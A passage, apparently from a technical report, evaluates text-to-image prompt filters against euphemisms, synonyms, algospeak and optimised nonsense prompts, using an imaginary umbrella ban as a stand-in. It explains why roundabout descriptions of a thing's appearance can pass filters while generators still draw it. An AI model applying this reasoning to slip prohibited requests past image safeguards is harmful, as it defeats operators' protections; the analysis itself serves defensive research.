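| Word matcher | 0.156 | 0.016 | 0.305 | 0.132 | 0.136 |
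| NSFW-Text-Classifier | 0.835 | 0.146 | 0.869 | 0.981 | 0.937 |
| DistilBERT checker | 0.635 | 0.022 | 0.756 | 0.982 | 0.952 |
| DistilRoBERTa checker | 0.407 | 0.011 | 0.683 | 0.791 | 0.773 |
| Azure | 0.324 | 0.002 | 0.459 | 0.630 | 0.580 |
| Google | 0.759 | 0.096 | 0.714 | 0.835 | 0.768 |
| OpenAI moderation | 0.438 | 0.001 | 0.697 | 0.707 | 0.695 |
| Llama-Guard-3 | 0 | 0 | not given | not given | not given |
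| GPT-4o-mini | 0.840 | 0.138 | 0.898 | 0.985 | 0.879 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 0.766 | 0.067 | 0.843 | 0.971 | 0.841 |
| GPT-4o | 0.908 | 0.548 | 0.925 | 0.991 | 0.875 |
| GPT-4o, with examples | 0.867 | 0.287 | 0.862 | 0.973 | 0.855 |

The word matcher, a keyword list, caught fewer than one in six of the prohibited prompts. Its accuracy of 0.682 looks respectable only because 10,000 of the 15,750 prompts were harmless. A checker that blocked nothing should score 0.635 on that set, so the word matcher's advantage was nearly five percentage points, a small gain. Llama-Guard-3 blocked nothing but has a listed accuracy of 0.681. That figure probably comes from a different subset, since the word matcher's own rates are consistent with the full counts.

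GPT-4o had the highest recall but blocked more than half of the harmless prompts. This may be partly because its instructions prohibited references to famous people and copyrighted characters as well as violence and nudity. Giving it sample prompts roughly halved its false-positive rate but also reduced recall somewhat. The harmless prompts had been filtered for harmlessness, so the false-positive rate could be higher on everyday traffic.

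All ten learned filters with results on the noise-level prompts caught a larger share of them than of the ordinary sexual prompts. The DistilBERT checker, for example, had a recall of 0.982 on the noise-level prompts and 0.756 on the sexual ones. The sexual category is probably the fairest comparison, because *Patronus* (2025), a paper on protecting generators, uses prompts from the same noise-level method in its tests against nudity. Turning a request into nonsense thus seems to have made it easier for these filters to catch. The word matcher, however, caught less than half as large a share of the noise-level prompts as of the ordinary sexual ones.

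Removing the non-dictionary words lowered recall for all ten learned filters, but the GPT checkers lost much more than the small classifiers. GPT-4o fell from 0.991 to 0.875, and the other GPT checkers lost between 11 and 13 percentage points, which put all four slightly below their recall on ordinary sexual prompts. NSFW-Text-Classifier fell from 0.981 to 0.937, and the other small classifiers lost 3 points or less.

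This fits the idea that strange words served as a warning sign, mainly for the large language models. There was nothing about gibberish in the GPT instructions, so any such reaction was the models' own. But some of the cleaned prompts may also have lost what made them produce a prohibited picture, in which case it was correct to let them through. Checking this requires generating pictures from the cleaned prompts.

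### Incoherence or explicit vocabulary?

The high recall on noise-level prompts may have little to do with incoherence. An optimised prompt can be gibberish as a whole and still contain explicit words, and a filter trained on sexual prompts would react to those words in any order. Jin and colleagues' paper opens with a prompt about a shouting old man, and the near-gibberish version keeps two of the original words and adds a synonym for a third. Chen and colleagues' average overlap of 0.004 for noise-level prompts doesn't rule out explicit words, because any that weren't in the original wouldn't count as shared.

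*Patronus* gives some evidence on the other side. It describes prompts from this method as free of the unsafe words that a detector would flag, and the word matcher caught only 13.2% of them. But the same matcher caught only 30.5% of the ordinary sexual prompts, so it misses plenty of explicit language. Its low score on the noise-level set shows little more than that the words on its list were uncommon there.

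The cleaned version doesn't settle whether GPT-4o was reacting to the oddness of the text or to explicit words. Cleaning barely changed the word matcher's recall, from 0.132 to 0.136, so the listed words were still there and losing them can't explain why GPT-4o caught fewer prompts. But the removed strings could have included misspelt or run-together explicit words that GPT-4o could read and a list could not, in which case cleaning removed vocabulary as well as oddness. The cleaned text was also still a jumble of dictionary words, so the experiment never compares nonsense with a coherent version of the same request.

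Vocabulary looks like the better explanation for the small classifiers, which kept nearly all of their recall. For the GPT models, either explanation could account for the 11 to 13 points they lost. Another noise-level method had a very low bypass rate in Jin and colleagues' end-to-end test. They attribute this to random tokens that a language model easily detects, but they didn't test that explanation separately.

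A clean test would vary vocabulary and coherence independently. With the umbrella ban it needs at least four kinds of prompt:

| | Natural order | Scrambled order |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | a man holding a red umbrella in the rain | rain a the umbrella holding in red a man |
| Harmless | a man holding a red balloon in the rain | rain a the balloon holding in red a man |

Scrambling a prompt destroys its grammar but keeps its words and length. Suppose a filter blocks 95% of the natural umbrella prompts and 97% of the scrambled ones. The 97% could be due to the word "umbrella" or to the scrambling. If the filter also blocks 2% of the natural balloon prompts and 40% of the scrambled ones, incoherence clearly has an effect, and the 40% also measures how often the filter would block harmless users who write incoherent prompts.

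Scrambled sentences are only a stand-in for optimised text, so the test should add two sets of real noise-level prompts, one that makes the generator draw umbrellas and another that makes it draw balloons. People would have to check both sets for umbrella words, including misspelt ones, and confirm what the pictures show. If a filter blocked both sets equally often, it would be reacting to the nonsense. Jin and colleagues took all their harmless prompts from a collection of real users' requests and included no deliberately made nonsense, so the bottom right-hand cell is empty for their experiment.

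## Euphemism: meaning that depends on context

A perplexity check does not flag "she passed away" because the words and grammar are ordinary, yet nearly every English speaker understands that she died. *CATs are Fuzzy PETs* (Gavidia, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines euphemisms as mild or indirect expressions that people use in place of more unpleasant or offensive ones. Many of these expressions also have a literal meaning, which makes them difficult for software. *A Report on the Euphemisms Detection Shared Task* (Lee, Feldman and Peng, 2022) contrasts a talent agent who was "between jobs", meaning unemployed, with voters who must choose "between jobs and the environment", where the phrase is literal. Only the rest of the sentence shows which meaning is intended.

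### Euphemism and its neighbours

Several other kinds of wording refer to a thing without using its usual name. The examples in the table come from an imaginary society that finds umbrellas embarrassing.

| Kind | How it works | Example | What the reader has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | Another word with nearly the same meaning | brolly | The word |
| Misspelling | The usual word with a letter changed | umbrela | The normal spelling |
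| Metaphor | Describes one thing as another | a black flower opening over the pavement | What the two have in common |
| Euphemism | A milder or vaguer expression | rain companion | The convention and the context |
| Code word | An ordinary word with a private meaning | pineapple | The group's agreement |
| Dog whistle | Innocent to most people, with a second message for insiders | "a city that stays dry", said to umbrella supporters | Who is speaking, and to whom |

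These kinds overlap. "Passed away" began as a metaphor that treats death as a departure, but it is now so conventional that few people notice the image. Researchers disagree about whether code words count as euphemisms. The shared task's definition excludes them, whereas Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) include them in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation*. Gavidia and colleagues object that Zhu and colleagues' system treats euphemisms as mere substitutions and actually detects inappropriate topics. That is a reasonable objection in linguistics, but a prompt checker only has to detect the topic, whether or not a linguist would call the wording a euphemism.

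The category matters more to the image generator. If a group of friends agrees that "pineapple" means umbrella, a request for a woman holding a pineapple will get past an umbrella filter, but the generator will draw a pineapple.

### The treadmill and the fixed list

A euphemism can lose its politeness as people come to associate it with the thing it was meant to soften. "Toilet" once referred to washing and dressing, then became a polite name for the room, and now strikes some speakers as too blunt, so they say "bathroom". Linguists call this the euphemism treadmill. Gavidia and colleagues conclude that no list of euphemisms can be definitive.

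On a moderated service, the ban itself can drive the change, and much faster. Zhu and colleagues point out that a group whose euphemism is banned need only invent another, which leaves moderators one step behind. Suppose users of the umbrella service switch to "canopy", then to "dome" and then to "shade", as the operator adds each word to the keyword list. Once all three are on the list, the service refuses pictures of forest canopies, cathedral domes and people sitting in the shade, while the users who want umbrellas have moved on to another word. Old entries catch fewer requests for umbrellas over time but still block harmless prompts.

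### Telling a euphemism from a literal phrase

Gavidia and colleagues collected what they call potentially euphemistic terms (PETs) and searched American web pages for them. They sorted the results by hand into 1,382 euphemistic and 583 literal passages covering 129 terms, 58 of which appeared in both senses.

They then replaced each euphemism with its plain meaning, for example "low-income" with "poor", and ran a sentiment model on both versions. On average, the probability it assigned to "negative" rose by 54.6%, and to "offensive" by 30.0%. These are relative changes (a rise from 1% to 2% counts as 100%), so the absolute differences may have been small. Zhu and colleagues found smaller effects when they replaced explicit terms with euphemisms and scored the sentences with Perspective, Google's toxicity detector. The average score fell from 0.612 to 0.522 for sexual terms, but only from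 0.235 to 0.232 for weapons.

People don't always agree on what counts as a euphemism. Five language experts labelled 500 of the passages, and on average two of them gave the same label 71.74% of the time. Some of that agreement is luck, which Krippendorff's alpha corrects for:

$$\alpha = 1-\frac{D_o}{D_e}.$$

Here $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The experts' alpha was 0.415. Their observed disagreement was about 28%, which implies that $D_e$ was about 48%.

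Some of the disputes wouldn't matter to a prompt filter, which needs only a term's meaning. For example, the experts sometimes all agreed that "slim" meant "skinny" but disagreed about whether it was a euphemism. In other cases, such as "freedom fighter", they disagreed about the meaning itself.

The 2022 shared task turned this collection into a competition. Teams trained their systems on 1,572 passages and labelled another 393, of which 276 were euphemistic. The organisers ranked them by macro-F1. For each class, precision $P$ is the share of the system's labels that are correct, $R$ is the recall, and

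$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Macro-F1 is the average of the two classes' F1 scores. A system that labeled every example euphemistic would be right 70% of the time on this test, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.41 because it would score zero on the literal class.

The winning team reached 0.881. In a separate experiment, a language model of the BERT family scored 0.740 on terms that were not in its training set and 0.825 after three examples of each, close to the 0.836 it scored with the full training set. This is encouraging for an operator trying to keep up with new euphemisms, since a few examples of each may be enough. But these were established English expressions that had probably appeared in the text the model originally learned from, and a newly invented phrase would be harder.

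The task was also easier than checking a prompt because the suspicious term in each passage was already marked. In *Searching for PETs*, Lee, Gavidia and colleagues (2022) tried to find the term first. Their method put the right phrase among its top two candidates in 725 of 1,382 sentences, or 52%.

Larger models still misjudge euphemisms. Firsich and Rios (2024), in *Can GPT4 Detect Euphemisms across Multiple Languages?*, won a later multilingual task with an average macro-F1 of 0.732. GPT-4 scored 0.831 in English but only 0.598 in Spanish. Biyik, Barak and colleagues (2026), in *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough*, found that GPT-4o called too many phrases euphemistic. On Turkish terms with no English equivalent, it labeled 77.0% of the examples euphemistic, when only 59.0% were. A prompt checker with the same bias would flag too many harmless prompts.

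Biyik and colleagues also trained a smaller model in one language and tested it in the other. After training on Turkish, it scored an F1 of 0.36 on English employment terms such as "between jobs" that have no Turkish equivalent. After training on English, it scored 0.90 on Turkish employment terms, but 82% of those examples were euphemistic. If the score counts only the euphemistic class, a model that always answered "euphemistic" would also score 0.90. These results give little sign that a model can learn euphemism in general from one language and recognise it in another.

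### Finding new euphemisms in a large collection of text

Zhu and colleagues started with a list of banned words and searched a large collection of posts for new words that people were using in the same way. Their method would work as follows on the umbrella service's records.

1. Take every sentence that contains "umbrella" and blank out the word.
2. Ask a language model to fill in the blank, and keep the sentence only if a banned word is among its first five guesses. "She shook the rain off her ___ and folded it" would probably stay, but "I bought a new ___" would go because almost anything fits.
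3. For every other word $c$ that the model knows, add up the probability $h_{c,m}$ of that word filling the blank in each remaining sentence $m$:

$$w_c=\sum_m h_{c,m}.$$

The words with the highest totals are the candidate euphemisms. If users have been writing "dome" to mean "umbrella", and the model has had further training on their prompts, "dome" should rank near the top.

Reference lists of known euphemisms included 50% of the top ten candidates from posts about drugs, 40% from posts about weapons and 70% from posts about sex. Among the top hundred, the shares fell to 36%, 20% and 19%. These figures are somewhat too low because the lists were incomplete. When the team examined ten supposed errors from the drug posts, only five were wrong.

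A second program predicted which banned word each euphemism stood for. It discarded sentences that used the euphemism in its ordinary sense and based its predictions on the rest. Its top prediction was right 20% of the time for drugs, 33% for weapons and 32% for sex, compared with 3%, 11% and 8% for random guessing. This is not accurate enough to block anything automatically, so a human moderator would have to check the predictions.

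The method is further limited for image prompts because it ranks single words. It could find "dome" but not "a folding canopy of red nylon". It also needs many sentences in which people use the new word, and a paraphrase that one user writes once doesn't provide them.

### Algospeak

Algospeak is wording that social media users adopt because they expect an algorithm to suppress the usual words. *Language, Place, and Social Media* (2026) cites "leg booty community" for "LGBT community" and the spelling "str8" for "straight". Under this report's definitions, "str8" is a token-level edit, while "leg booty community" is closer to a code word that depends on sound.

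Much disguised wording is innocent. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who disguise words such as "lesbian" or "dead" because they worry that the platform will hide posts containing them. *Black Content Creators' Responses and Resistance Strategies on TikTok* (2023) likewise presents algospeak as a response to excessive moderation that can cost people their income. Disguised wording is therefore weak evidence of a prohibited request. Someone whose harmless prompts have been refused before may write "umbrela stand" simply to get a picture of an umbrella stand.

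*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (2026) treats algospeak as a trade-off between avoiding detection and being understood. If writers change the wording too much, most of the audience can no longer follow most of the conversation, and algospeak becomes a private code. Image prompts involve a similar trade-off, with the text encoder in place of the human audience.

Zhu and colleagues expect defenders to benefit from a trade-off between evading detection and being understood. Their method relies on the surrounding sentence, so a writer who wants to evade it has to disguise the context too, and may end up with text that nobody understands. They could not test this because they had no collection of posts in which people used euphemisms purely to avoid moderation.

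Language models define slang more accurately when given context. In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly defined 70% of a sample of queer slang terms when given only the term, and all of them when given what the study calls "slang-informed context". For Llama 4 Scout, the figures were 64% and 90%. Image prompts seldom provide that much context. For example, the prompt "two friends with domes, street photo" gives a model little information about what "domes" means.

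Explaining coded language to the model may also help. *IYKYK* (2025), a study of extremist slang, cites earlier work in which a language model explained antisemitic dog whistles better when the prompt first defined the concept. In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) gave three models a list of ways people disguise meaning and tested them on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. Their list raised macro-F1 over the best existing list of this kind by 4.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 2.2 for DeepSeek V4 and 1.3 for Sonnet 4.6. These gains are modest, but an operator can get them by editing the checker's instructions, without training anything. A list of ways to disguise meaning should also go out of date more slowly than a list of words.

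Choosing a model still involves a compromise. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026) tested models on coded language in Chinese reviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash found the most cases but raised more false alarms, a small Qwen model had the highest precision, and DeepSeek-V3.2 had the best balance.

### Alarming words in harmless prompts

Keyword lists can block harmless requests as well as miss prohibited ones that contain no alarming words. Qi and colleagues include among their harmless examples a prompt for bridesmaid dresses in "nude tones" and another for a medical training exercise on "gunshot wounds". A list containing "nude" and "gunshot" would block both.

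Taking the two words off the list would let these prompts through, along with others that really do ask for nudity or violence. The umbrella ban shows why no choice of single words can solve this. Compare two prompts:

- boy painting the umbrella under the tree
- the boy painting under the umbrella tree

The first is a request for an umbrella, and the second is a request for a boy sitting under an umbrella tree, a real kind of plant. They contain the same words the same number of times, so any rule based only on which words are present must block both or allow both. Adding up a weight for each word doesn't help, because the totals are equal.

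To block "a commuter under a folding canopy of red nylon", the list must also contain at least one of those words. "Canopy" would block rainforests and four-poster beds, "folding" would block folding chairs, and "nylon" would block nylon tents. Listing pairs of words, such as "folding" with "canopy", would cause fewer mistakes, but 10,000 words make about 50 million pairs, and this pair would still block a market stall with a folding canopy.

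A learned filter can use word order and context, but it doesn't necessarily use them well. Qi and colleagues ran several filters on harmless captions from the Conceptual Captions and COCO collections.

| Filter | Conceptual Captions blocked | COCO captions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Azure | 2.0% | 0.15% |
| AWS | 4.0% | 1.25% |
| NSFW Text Classifier | 29.4% | 35.1% |
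| GuardT2I | 72.8% | 47.7% |

The NSFW Text Classifier blocked more than a third of COCO captions, which describe everyday photographs. Few of these captions mention anything like nudity or gunshots, so alarming words probably don't explain the high figures. The classifier seems to have treated ordinary descriptions of people and places as suspicious. In Jin and colleagues' test, what appears to be the same classifier blocked 14.6% of harmless prompts from real users, so the rate depends heavily on the kind of text. Qi and colleagues were also comparing these filters with their own competing filter, which is a reason to want independent replication.

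The low figures don't prove that a filter takes context into account. A filter that rarely blocks anything, like OpenAI's moderation tool in Jin and colleagues' test, will allow the prompt about bridesmaids even if it can't interpret "nude tones". A useful test would pair prompts that share an alarming word but differ in meaning, and count how often the filter classifies both correctly.

### What a thing does and what it looks like

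An umbrella can be described by its function, as "something that keeps a commuter dry", or by its appearance, as "a dome of red cloth stretched over thin metal ribs, on a stick with a curved handle". A person can guess the object from either description, although the first could equally mean a raincoat or a bus shelter.

An image generator has to produce particular shapes and colours. Given the functional description, it may draw any of the three objects, since all of them keep a commuter dry. The description of the appearance specifies most of the shape, so the result may look like an umbrella even if the text encoder never connects the description with the word. Generators learn from captioned pictures, and a caption is more likely to mention what a picture shows than what an object is for. Spingarn and colleagues found that newer generators assemble much of a scene from separate words,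 which also suggests that describing appearance works better, because "dome", "ribs" and "handle" each contribute something that can be drawn.

Everyday euphemisms often describe appearance poorly. "Between jobs" doesn't suggest a particular image, and a generator might draw a man on a sofa or a man walking from one office to another. *Detecting Euphemisms with Literal Descriptions and Visual Imagery* (2022) describes a system that used a text-to-image model to draw both the euphemistic term and its literal description, then gave a classifier information from both pictures along with the text. The system came second in the 2022 shared task with a macro-F1 of 0.872. Lee, Feldman and Peng report that the pictures brought a statistically significant improvement, although it is unclear how the classifier used them.

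A prompt checker that judges text only by its meaning can therefore go wrong in two ways. "A woman walking with her rain companion" refers to an umbrella in the imaginary society, but the generator may well draw a dog. "A man holding a giant red toadstool over his head in a storm" does mean a toadstool, but the picture could be hard to tell from one of a man with an umbrella. The operator has to decide whether such a look-alike breaks the rule, and an image checker is better able to detect it than a text filter.

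## Why a euphemism can pass a keyword list and a learned filter

An operator who discovers that a "folding canopy" got past the umbrella ban can add the phrase to the keyword list or retrain the classifier. After enough repairs of this kind, it might seem, nothing will get through. The argument against that hope has four premises:

1. Many descriptions lead to the same picture.
2. A filter covers only the descriptions that someone listed or that resemble its training examples.
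3. Fluent text raises no alarm by its form.
4. The generator still draws the scene.

If all four are true, some prompts will look safe to the filter and still produce a prohibited picture.

"Some" could mean half of all reworded prompts or one in a million. The argument also needs a single prompt that meets every condition at once. Suppose half of all roundabout descriptions of umbrellas pass the prompt checker, and half make the generator draw an umbrella. If these are the same descriptions, half of all attempts succeed, but if the two halves don't overlap, none do, because any description vague enough to pass is too vague for the generator to draw an umbrella. The premises don't establish which case is closer to the truth, so each premise needs checking against evidence.

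### Many descriptions, one picture

If the man, the holding, the colour, the umbrella and the rain in "a man holding a red umbrella in the rain" can each be worded in four ways, there are $4^5=1{,}024$ prompts for roughly one scene. When only the umbrella is banned, a filter can catch all of them by recognising the four wordings for "umbrella", and can ignore the 256 ways of writing the rest.

The count grows again when someone describes the umbrella by its parts. With four parts (the dome, the cloth, the ribs and the handle) and five wordings for each, there are $5^4=625$ descriptions of the object alone. A list can't cover descriptions that multiply this quickly, but a filter that responds to meaning doesn't need to list them if it treats all 625 as the same thing.

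There is also evidence that plain description is enough to reproduce a kind of picture. *InGuard* (2026), a paper from Alibaba, describes a benchmark in which a vision-language model wrote English and Chinese prompts from real images, and five open generators drew pictures from those prompts. An automated judge flagged between 21.6% and 94.0% of the pictures from the risky prompts, depending on the category and the generator, even though nobody had optimised the wording. However, the prompts could use explicit words, so these results don't show how well description works when the obvious word is missing.

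### What a filter covers

The claim about coverage is true by construction for a keyword list, but it is an open question for a learned filter, which is trained to recognise prompts it has never seen.

Liu and colleagues tested this in 2024 with the dataset they built for Latent Guard, the filter that compares a prompt with each banned concept inside the generator's text encoder. They started with 723 prohibited concepts. A language model wrote short captions that each contained the name of a concept, and then a safe counterpart for each caption. Two further versions kept the prohibited caption but replaced the concept's name, either with a synonym or with optimised text that the encoder should place near the original. In the umbrella version of the experiment, one item might look like this:

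| Version | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Explicit | a commuter waits under a red umbrella |
| Synonym | a commuter waits under a red brolly |
| Optimised | a commuter waits under a red *(string of nonsense)* |
| Safe | a commuter waits in glorious sunshine |

The optimised version is a hybrid of a token-level edit and a noise-level prompt, because most of the sentence stays readable. Latent Guard's training data covered 578 of the concepts and contained only explicit captions and their safe counterparts, with no synonyms or optimised strings.

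The table shows the share of prompts that each filter classified correctly for those 578 concepts. The two distance filters have no special training and use CLIP or BERT to measure how close a prompt is to a banned concept.

| Filter | Explicit | Synonym | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list | 0.805 | 0.549 | 0.587 |
| CLIP distance | 0.628 | 0.557 | 0.504 |
| BERT distance | 0.632 | 0.549 | 0.509 |
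| Language model | 0.747 | 0.764 | 0.867 |
| Latent Guard | 0.868 | 0.828 | 0.829 |

Half the prompts in each test were safe, so a filter that blocked nothing would score 0.5. Accuracy is then the average of the true-positive rate (TPR) and the share of safe prompts allowed, which gives

$$\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}=2\times\text{accuracy}-1,$$

where FPR is the false-positive rate. The keyword list's 0.549 on synonyms therefore means that it blocked prohibited prompts only about 10 percentage points more often than safe ones. Even that small margin owes something to luck, because some of the synonyms happened to be on the list too. With the other 145 concepts, which Liu and colleagues kept out of training, the list scored 0.482. It was blocking safe prompts slightly more often than prohibited ones.

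All three tests used the same safe prompts, so a filter with fixed settings has the same false-positive rate in each. Any difference in its accuracy therefore comes from the prohibited prompts, and doubling that difference gives the change in the true-positive rate. Replacing the banned word with a synonym lowered the true-positive rate by 51 points for the keyword list and 8 points for Latent Guard.

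The keyword list failed on both synonyms and optimised nonsense text. The language model caught the optimised text about 21 percentage points more often than the synonyms, and 24 points more often than captions that named the concept outright. Nonsense is unlikely to express a prohibited idea more clearly than the idea's own name, so the model was probably reacting to the nonsense itself, as the GPT checkers in Jin and colleagues' tests may have done.

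The language model's scores need qualifying because it was an "uncensored" model with seven billion parameters, far weaker than what a large service would use in 2026, and it received general instructions instead of the list of concepts. The synonyms were also easier to catch than euphemisms, because the instructions for writing them asked for words just as severe as the original, whereas a euphemism is supposed to be milder. For example, a filter that recognises "brolly" as "umbrella" may still miss "rain companion".

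The result for Latent Guard counts against a strict version of the premise. It scored 0.824 on synonyms for the 145 concepts absent from its training, almost the same as before, so its coverage extended beyond the words it was trained on.

The learned filter still depended on its list of concepts. When Liu and colleagues cut the list to a tenth, accuracy on synonyms fell from 0.828 to 0.772 for concepts in the training set, and from 0.824 to 0.615 for unfamiliar concepts. Training seems to have made up for many of the missing entries. However, the shortened list of unfamiliar concepts had only about 15 entries, against 58 for the familiar ones, which may explain part of the gap. On Unsafe Diffusion, a separate collection of prompts, halving the list lowered accuracy from 0.794 to 0.600.

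### What the safe prompts taught the filter

Liu and colleagues also retrained Latent Guard with parts missing, a procedure known as ablation. The most revealing version left out the safe prompts.

During training, Latent Guard pulls the embedding $h_u$ of a prohibited prompt towards its concept's embedding $h_c$ and pushes a set $N$ of other prompts away. The usual loss for this kind of training, with one prompt to pull closer, is

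$$\mathcal{L}=-\ln\frac{e^{s(h_c,h_u)/\tau}}{e^{s(h_c,h_u)/\tau}+\sum_{n\in N}e^{s(h_c,n)/\tau}},$$

where $s$ measures similarity and $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss responds to it. The loss is small when the prohibited prompt is much closer to its concept than anything in $N$ is. In the full system, $N$ contains prohibited prompts about other concepts, the safe counterpart of this prompt, and the safe counterparts of the others. The ablated version kept only the prohibited prompts about other concepts.

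| AUC, training concepts | Explicit | Synonym | Optimised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.985 | 0.914 | 0.908 |
| Without safe prompts | 0.922 | 0.607 | 0.587 |
| Without the layer that weighs words | 0.975 | 0.908 | 0.818 |

Without safe prompts, the filter still did well when the banned word was present, but on synonyms it scored not far above 0.5, the level of guessing. Testing it only on explicit prompts would have made it look like a good filter. This is the best evidence here that a learned filter can rely on surface cues, in this case the same word appearing in both the concept and the prompt.

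It is harder to say why the safe prompts helped so much. Liu and colleagues say that a matched pair isolates the concept. But pairs alone don't force a filter to learn meaning. The explicit captions all contained the banned word and the safe ones didn't, so the filter could also have solved this training task by matching words.

The ablation removed all safe prompts at once, so its result has more than one possible explanation. A filter trained without harmless text may not learn to place it far from the banned concepts, and the AUC measures that separation. The language model was also told to turn each prohibited caption into a very positive statement, so the filter may have learned to tell grim captions from cheerful ones. That would help it catch synonyms, since a "just as severe" wording keeps the grim tone, but would help little against a cheerful euphemism. A better ablation would keep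 harmless prompts on unrelated subjects, some of them gloomy, and remove only those matched to prohibited captions.

Removing the layer that weighs each word, by contrast, lowered AUC by nine points on optimised text but by less than one on synonyms. Finding the relevant part of a sentence apparently matters more when that part is a string of nonsense.

Two later systems also give harmless concepts a larger role. *PurifyGen* (2025) argues that closeness to a prohibited concept is unreliable by itself, because an embedding can be close to both prohibited and permitted directions, or to neither. It therefore classifies text as risky only if the text is at least as close to the prohibited concepts as to a set of clean ones. *Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) likewise compares a prompt with whole distributions of harmful and benign concepts. For the umbrella ban, such a system could check whether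 "something red over her head in the rain" is nearer to umbrellas or to hoods and hats, which is more useful than measuring only how near it is to umbrellas.

### Training on paraphrases

If a filter covers what it was trained on, the obvious remedy is to train it on paraphrases. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) tried this with six open guard models, which are learned filters for chatbots. They used chatbot responses, so the results apply to image prompts only by analogy.

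In one test, a language model paraphrased each response and discarded any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Between 36% and 75% of the responses that a guard had confidently rated unsafe, depending on the guard, had at least one paraphrase that reversed the verdict, compared with fewer than 1% of those confidently rated safe. Reversals from unsafe to safe are the more worrying kind for an operator because they let unsafe content through.

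The high figures need some care because values of exactly 50% and 75% suggest that few responses were in the confidently unsafe group. The chance of at least one reversal also grows with the number of paraphrases tried. If each paraphrase independently had a 5% chance of reversing the verdict, ten paraphrases would give about a 40% chance of at least one reversal.

Training then pushed a guard's scores for all paraphrases of a response towards one shared target. The average rate of reversals fell from 27.9% to 9.1% for the larger Granite Guardian model and from 44.5% to 24.7% for the larger Llama Guard. Both also became about two percentage points more accurate on a separate safety test.

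Using the mean score as the target often produced the fewest reversals, but accuracy fell. There were fewer reversals partly because this target pushed everything towards "safe", and a guard that approves every paraphrase never reverses its decision. Pinneri and Louizos got better results from a target that usually leaned towards the less safe scores.

They also tried styles that were absent from training, including legalese and pirate talk, and concluded that the improvement carried over. Their results for the two larger guards are more mixed. Reversals of confident "unsafe" verdicts fell from 58% to 37% for Llama Guard and from 20% to 17% for Granite Guardian. But reversals of confident "safe" verdicts rose from 6% to 10% for Llama Guard and from 19% to 27% for Granite Guardian. On an image service, reversing a "safe" verdict would block a harmless prompt because of its style.

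Training a filter on paraphrases therefore widens its coverage but doesn't remove the limit. The filter learns from the kind of paraphrase a language model writes when told to preserve the meaning, and a euphemism that depends on a convention among users may be nothing like that.

The operator could also block more, for example every prompt that mentions rain. This would defeat the argument in the sense that very few umbrella prompts would still look safe. But *Keep It CALM* (2026), on safeguards that act during generation, points out that a safeguard should also be judged by how selectively it preserves permitted content. It adds that definitions of "unsafe" and "benign" are incomplete and vary between cultures. Even the umbrella ban has unclear cases, such as parasols and cocktail umbrellas.

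### Is fluent text above suspicion?

The perplexity tests on chatbots showed that a detector that measures fluency can't identify a good paraphrase. But fluent wording can still be unusual. People who want an umbrella normally write "umbrella", so a reader may wonder why someone took the trouble to write "a folding canopy of red nylon on a curved stick".

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) provides data on how human readers and filters differ in judging such prompts. In a 2023 public competition, participants looked for innocent-seeming prompts that made generators produce unsafe pictures. Five trained raters judged each of about 1,500 submissions, as did a set of commercial-grade text and image classifiers.

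The raters considered 731 of the prompts unsafe, or at least did not agree by majority that they were safe. The text classifiers passed 504 of those, or 69%. They did worst on coded language and on prompts that relied on one thing looking like another. Of the 504 prompts that passed, 87% had produced a picture that the raters also considered unsafe.

This suggests that a fluent prompt can still seem suspicious to a reader who considers its purpose. However, the raters had an advantage because they saw each prompt with the picture it produced, which makes a prompt look more suspicious. The percentages also don't describe ordinary traffic, since participants submitted only prompts that had already worked.

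A language model could be told to look for needlessly roundabout wording, but it would then flag people who don't know the direct word, people writing in a second language, and people who avoid a word because an earlier filter blocked it. It could also flag the output of programs that turn pictures into prompts, which tend to describe at length. The form of a fluent text can be a clue, so the premise is too strong as stated, but the clue seems too weak to justify blocking by itself.

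### One sentence, two readings

The last premise is that the generator still draws the scene. Liu and colleagues checked this indirectly by generating pictures from all their prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and running two automatic image classifiers on them. The classifiers flagged 23.2% of the pictures from explicit captions, 22.3% from synonyms and 22.1% from optimised text, so the rewording barely changed the rate. But the rate was low even for explicit captions, and a flagged picture didn't necessarily show the thing the caption had named. The rest of the sentence was also unchanged and could have made a picture look grim on its own.

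Newer generators make the premise more plausible. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 with five generators built on multimodal language models, with all external filters switched off. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, the two Stable Diffusion versions produced unsafe pictures 28% and 20% of the time on average, compared with 30% to 61% for the other five generators.

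Much of the difference came from comprehension, and older generators seemed safer partly because they understood prompts less well. On 50 convoluted prompts from an internet forum, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, one of the two Stable Diffusion versions tested, produced garbled pictures 80% of the time, and it did nearly as badly on harmless versions of the same sentences. None of the other five generators exceeded 5.5%. When the team translated the descriptive prompts into Chinese, neither version of Stable Diffusion produced any unsafe pictures, because neither could follow the request. Janus, one of the newer designs, produced them 18% of the time.

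These prompts were mostly crude rather than euphemistic. Even when a generator interprets a sentence correctly, it may leave part of the scene out of the image, which would fit the low end-to-end success of fluent rewording in Jin and colleagues' tests.

A euphemism works only if the filter fails to detect something the generator can still depict. One reason this happens is that the two are trained on different data. "A dome of red cloth on thin ribs" may not resemble any of a text classifier's prohibited examples, while the generator was trained on many captioned pictures of domes, cloth and ribs and can combine them.

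The filter and the generator also produce different outputs. The filter reduces the whole prompt to one decision. If it gives the prompt a 40% chance of meaning an umbrella and the threshold is 50%, the prompt passes. The generator still has to draw something over the man's head, and an umbrella may be the most likely object even at 40%.

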